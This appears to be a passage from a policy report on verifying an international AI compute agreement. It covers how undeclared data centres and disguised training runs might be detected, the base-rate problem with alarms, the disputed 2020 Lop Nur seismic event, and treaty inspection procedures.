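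Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each meant to expose any large violation on its own. To do that, a layer has to cover false declarations, undeclared work at declared sites and undeclared data centres. An evader will choose whichever of these the layers cover worst. Suppose three independent layers each catch 80% of violations at declared sites but only 30% of undeclared data centres. Together they would miss less than 1% of the violations at declared sites but 34% of the undeclared data centres, so a rational evader would build an undeclared data centre.

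| Layer | How it would deal with an undeclared data centre | What could defeat it there |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips refuse to do unapproved work | Older chips without the features, or flaws in newer ones |
| Devices that record network traffic | Inspectors also trace chips from the factory, or seal servers that refuse unapproved work | Chips sold before tracing or sealing began |
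| Sensors for power and other physical signals | The same two methods, so that each layer can use a different one | The same older chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report it | A small or loyal team |
| Interviews | Employees contradict one another or reveal it by mistake | Staff who lie well, or whom the monitor never meets |
| National intelligence | Agencies recruit sources, intercept messages and break into computers | Good counter-intelligence |

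The last column shows why the six layers may offer much less protection than six independent checks. An undeclared data centre full of chips that predate the registry could escape all three technical layers, leaving only the three that depend on people. A state that picks a loyal team and isolates it weakens whistleblowing, interviews and part of its rivals' intelligence work at once. Baker and colleagues recognise some of this overlap. They call locked chips only partly redundant with the other layers, because the monitor would first have to find older data centres by less technical means.

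Layers can also strengthen one another. A state that wanted to disable the security features in its chips would need engineers to find a flaw or alter the design, and any of those engineers could inform on it. A specialist in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people in a company would normally know about a change to an existing design. Bollfrass found a similar effect in nuclear history, where stricter IAEA inspections tended to go with more accurate intelligence. Even inspectors who only check the accounts of declared plants make it harder to divert people and material to secret ones.

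Baker and colleagues expect that evaders could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, but the three layers that depend on people need relatively little preparation. A compute agreement signed soon would therefore have to rely mostly on informants, interviews and spies, and states have hidden large projects from all three before.

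## From an alarm to a finding

An informant's tip or an alarm from a power meter gives the monitor a place to look, but it does not establish that anybody has broken a rule. When violations are rare, even a very good detector can produce mostly false alarms.

### Rare attacks and frequent alarms

In 1999 the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson worked this out for intrusion detection. He imagined a computer system that logs a million records a day. Two attacks a day leave ten records each, so 20 of the million records belong to attacks. Suppose a detector flags all 20, and wrongly flags one innocent record in 1,000. An analyst receives about 1,020 alarms a day, of which only about 2% are real.

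A more sensitive detector would not help, because this one already catches every attack. The false alarm rate has to fall to one in 100,000 before two-thirds of the alarms are real. Axelsson concluded that the usefulness of an intrusion detector depends mainly on how well it avoids false alarms, not on how many attacks it recognises. The general formula is

share of alarms that are real = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f),

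where b is the base rate, d is the chance that a violation sets off the alarm, and f is the chance that an innocent case does. People who hear that a detector wrongly flags only one innocent case in 1,000 tend to assume that an alarm is almost certainly right. Psychologists call this mistake the base-rate fallacy.

### One violator among 1,000 data centres

The same arithmetic applies to the power-meter detector that Kimpson and colleagues designed to find hidden training. At a false alarm rate of 1% per five-minute recording, an innocent site sets off about three false alarms a day, so 1,000 sites set off about 2,900. If one of the sites is training a forbidden model using the most effective disguise, it adds about 78 alarms, so fewer than 3% of the day's alarms are real.

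A site with 78 alarms would stand out among sites with three, so it makes sense to add up each site's recordings. The day-long version of the test catches 87% of these disguised runs, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. On average, the 999 innocent sites produce about one false alarm and the violator produces 0.87 real ones, so 0.87 / (0.87 + 0.999) = 47% of alarms are real. That is enough to justify visiting the site, much as a bank's suspicious activity report can justify an investigation, but far too weak to justify fining its owner.

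Suppose the monitor then checks the flagged site another way, such as by rerunning a sample of its declared work. For illustration, assume this second check confirms 80% of real violations and wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms.

| Violators | First alarm is right | Right if the second check confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 in 1,000 sites | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 10 in 1,000 | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% | 93% |
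| 1 in 10,000 | 8% | 58% |

With one violator in 1,000, when a fairly crude second check also flags a site, the chance of a violation rises from 47% to 93%. But a monitor who acts only when both checks flag a site catches 70% of violators instead of 87%. If the second check finds nothing, the chance of a violation is still about 15%. The monitor also doesn't know which row of the table applies, because nobody knows how many violators there are.

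The improvement depends on the two checks making different errors. Suppose ten of the 1,000 sites do permitted work with a regular cycle that always sets off the power detector. Only 7% of alarms are then correct. A second check whose errors are independent of the detector's raises this share to 56%. A second sensor that responds to the same cycle confirms all ten false alarms, so the share stays at about 7%.

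The number of false alarms also depends on how often the monitor restarts its test. If it began a new test at every site each morning, about 300 innocent sites would set off at least one false alarm within a year. The running total that Kimpson and colleagues keep for each site avoids this problem.

### The dispute over 22 June 2020

Governments are still arguing over a seismic alarm that no second check has confirmed or ruled out. At 9:18 universal time on 22 June 2020, a monitoring station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan recorded faint shaking. The station is about 720 kilometres from Lop Nur in western China, where the country held its last acknowledged nuclear test in 1996.

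On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a senior American arms control official, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test that day and used decoupling to hide it. Liang (2026) describes this in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* as the first direct American accusation that China had broken its obligations under the test-ban treaty. In 2019 the State Department had written only that China "probably" carried out several tests or experiments related to nuclear weapons in 2018.

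The CTBTO, the test-ban organisation that runs the monitoring network, responded the same day that it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. On 17 February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, gave the magnitude as 2.75. According to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), he saw "very little possibility" that the event was anything but an explosion. In a new statement that day, CTBTO (2026) said its network had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart. The network can identify events consistent with a nuclear test of about 500 tons or more. These events were far below that level, so the organisation could not say with confidence what had caused them.

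The organisation's two statements are compatible, because a station can record shaking that nobody can explain. But Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why the organisation mentioned the events only in the second. Readers can easily read too much into the first statement, which two CSIS analysts quoted to support their finding that geological databases showed no seismic event at the test site.

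China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that American testing would resume "on an equal basis" with other countries, although his energy secretary later said this would not include nuclear explosions. On 23 February Yeaw spoke a little more cautiously of a "probable explosion", the Associated Press reported in Newsday. He said the signal looked like a single blast, unlike the signals from mines, and that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows to its Nevada site. China's ambassador repeated the denial the same day.

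### Why the evidence doesn't settle it

NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, independently found the 9:18 signal. The signal's compression waves were strong compared with its sideways waves, as they would be in an explosion. But a small earthquake can produce the same pattern, especially when only one good station records it. NORSAR concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

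Faint tremors are also common in the region. Kitov (2026) searched the network's data for 21 to 23 June for signals that closely matched recordings of earlier events (*An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform crosscorrelation*). In an area slightly larger than mainland France, he found 30 small events, 12 of them on 22 June. The organisation's reviewed bulletin listed only one. Twenty of the 30 happened in the same nine hours of the day, which suggests that most came from mining and other industry. The 9:18 signal also falls within those hours. No analyst has checked these automatic results, and Kitov does not discuss the 9:18 signal. Still, if about ten such events a day are normal in the region, one faint tremor is weak evidence of a test.

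Satellite images did not settle the question either. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared photographs of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and found no significant change. Lop Nur is large, so a test could have happened elsewhere on the site, or in those tunnels without leaving anything visible from above.

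Estimates of the event's size depend on assumptions about it. Yeaw's figure of 10 tons is for an ordinary nuclear explosion in hard rock, while NORSAR estimated 3 to 15 tons. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), an August analysis from the Berlin research institute SWP, multiplies 10 tons by a decoupling factor of 20 to 40 to get 200 to 400 tons, which would match American claims that China was preparing tests of hundreds of tons.

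SWP then argues that such a large yield strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, since the chemical explosions that states use in permitted weapons experiments are smaller. This argument is circular because the yield is large only if the explosion took place in a cavity, which is part of what the United States has to prove. An independent analyst told *Science* that an ordinary chemical explosion of a few tons could have produced the signal.

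SWP also suggests that the second event was the cavity collapsing. CTBTO's published coordinates for the two events are nearly 60 kilometres apart, which would rule out a collapse if they were accurate. They are also more than 100 kilometres from the test site, according to Osugi. But NORSAR thinks the available recordings can't fix the location precisely, so the coordinates are weak evidence against both the collapse and the accusation.

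Christopher Ford, who once held DiNanno's post, finds the accusation highly credible. In *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* (2026), he argues that American officials must have secret intelligence, because they also described China's preparations. He may be right, but outsiders can't check. According to Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026), officials have not revealed whether they have evidence such as intercepted conversations or radioactive traces.

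Even if everyone reasoned correctly from the same recording, differences in what they believed beforehand could explain much of the disagreement. Suppose the signal is three times as likely if China held a test as if it did not. An official who already thought a test was 50% likely, based on secret sources, should raise that estimate to 75%, while someone who started at 1% should raise theirs to about 3%.

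SWP still judged the evidence inconclusive in August 2026, although it thought the accusation deserved to be taken seriously. On 30 September the United States set off a chemical explosion underground to improve its detection of small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). Such experiments may help analysts interpret future signals, and perhaps this one if they reanalyse the recordings.

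### Inspections that nobody can order yet

The Columbia University seismologist Paul Richards thinks that data from China's own earthquake network, which is largely closed to outsiders, could settle the matter. Robert Floyd, the head of the test-ban organisation, says in a speech, *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd* (2026), that the monitoring network "was never meant to stand alone". The test-ban treaty would also let states pursue the matter through consultations with each other, confidence-building measures and on-site inspections, but only once it enters into force. That still requires nine ratifications, including those of China, Russia and the United States.

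A member state could then request an inspection, but the organisation's Executive Council would have to approve it. Under the treaty's text, at least 30 of the council's 51 members must vote in favour within four days of the request, and inspectors should arrive within six. They may search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres that is no more than 50 kilometres across. If the published coordinates were right, a single inspection could not have covered both 2020 events.

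Inspectors would look for traces that a distant seismometer cannot detect. They could find a buried cavity by measuring gravity or the ground's electrical resistance, or by sending vibrations through the rock. Some traces soon disappear. Radioactive xenon-133, for example, has a half-life of about five days, so almost none would be left after a few months. Inspectors at Lop Nur today might still find a cavity, but they would have much more trouble showing what happened inside it six years ago.

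The organisation has practised such an inspection in Namibia. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reports that the exercise ran from 10 October to 20 November 2026, with about 250 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment. *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (Hartman, 2026) gives the search area as about 900 square kilometres. Floyd told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that some participants played the inspectors, others the inspected state, and others the states that had requested the inspection. Because the organisers had planted the evidence, the exercise can test procedures and equipment but cannot show how often inspectors would catch a state that had months to hide the evidence.

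The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections and reverses the voting rule, so an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. This makes it much harder for a suspect's allies to block an inspection, but easier for a rival to demand one to spy or cause trouble. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

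For AI computing, the convention's voting rule has the clear advantage of speed. A cluster of 3,200 H100s could pass the treaty draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in nine days, so a six-day wait would use up most of the time available to stop it. But members would have to accept visits that find nothing. In the example with 1,000 data centres and one violator, about half of the visits that follow an alarm would be to innocent sites. If every such visit embarrassed the accuser, governments might stop requesting visits.

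### Agreeing on rules before there is a suspect

Exchanging information in advance can resolve some disputes without an inspection. Osugi suggests that China could have announced any planned chemical explosion above 300 tons, as the treaty encourages its members to do. This might have helped in 2020 if the signal came from a large mine blast. Because miners fire their charges in sequence, a 300-ton blast can look like a single explosion of 3 to 10 tons. That is within NORSAR's range, although Yeaw says the signal did not resemble mining.

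Rodgers and Bermudez propose reciprocal visits to the American, Chinese and Russian test sites. The Biden administration invited observers to Nevada, but China and Russia declined. Rodgers and Bermudez also point out that the treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. The United States interprets the ban as covering any self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. Without an agreed definition, two governments could accept the same evidence and still disagree about whether a very small experiment was a violation.

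As a fallback, they suggest that states could permit and openly monitor very small tests, perhaps below 500 tons. This would bring the legal limit closer to what the network can identify, but it would allow some of what the treaty is supposed to ban. A limit can also cause disputes about whether an explosion exceeded it. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, but accusations of cheating and mutual distrust kept that agreement from entering into force until 1990.

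A compute agreement could make findings easier by banning something that inspectors can observe directly. Under the treaty draft's limit on unmonitored clusters, an inspector who found 500 unregistered H100s in a warehouse would have found a violation without having to prove that anyone had trained a model on them. The American ban on structuring cash transactions works in a similar way, and both rules have the drawback of catching people who did nothing else wrong.

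The parties would also have to agree on what happens when an operator cannot explain an alarm. They could set a deadline for an explanation, specify which records the operator must produce, and treat a refusal to admit inspectors as a violation. Honest operators lose data too, so the parties would need to decide how much missing data is acceptable.

### After the training run ends

A finished training run leaves no equivalent of radioactive gas. The rhythm in the power draw stops, and the chips can move on to permitted work. The model is a file that can fit on a pocket-sized drive, so an inspection that fails to find it is only weak evidence that no training took place.

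Investigators would do better with records that the operator doesn't control. An electricity company's archive might still show that a site drew 45 megawatts for three months, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s. That would help establish when a large computation took place, but not whether it was training. Sales records and chip serial numbers could show who bought the hardware, and former employees could describe what it was used for. If somebody releases the finished model, evaluators could test whether it is more capable than its declared training compute would suggest, although a better algorithm might explain the difference.

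A declared data centre could leave much stronger evidence if it had the recording devices that Cankaya proposes. The monitor would already hold the hashes, so months later it could still demand the matching data and rerun part of the work. The operator would have to keep the data for as long as the monitor might need it. An undeclared site would have no such records, and inspectors who arrived after the chips had gone might find only an empty building with an unusually large power supply and cooling system.

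Somebody must then decide what the evidence proves. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can investigate and fine a company, which can challenge the decision in court. Under the test-ban treaty, the organisation supplies data and analysis, but the member states make the final judgement about what an event was. A compute treaty could copy that arrangement, which would spare its technical staff from accusing a powerful member. But each government would then weigh the shared evidence alongside its own secret intelligence and political interests, and the parties could remain as divided as governments are over the June 2020 event. A panel that could issue binding findings could end a dispute sooner, provided the parties accepted its authority before any of them came under suspicion.
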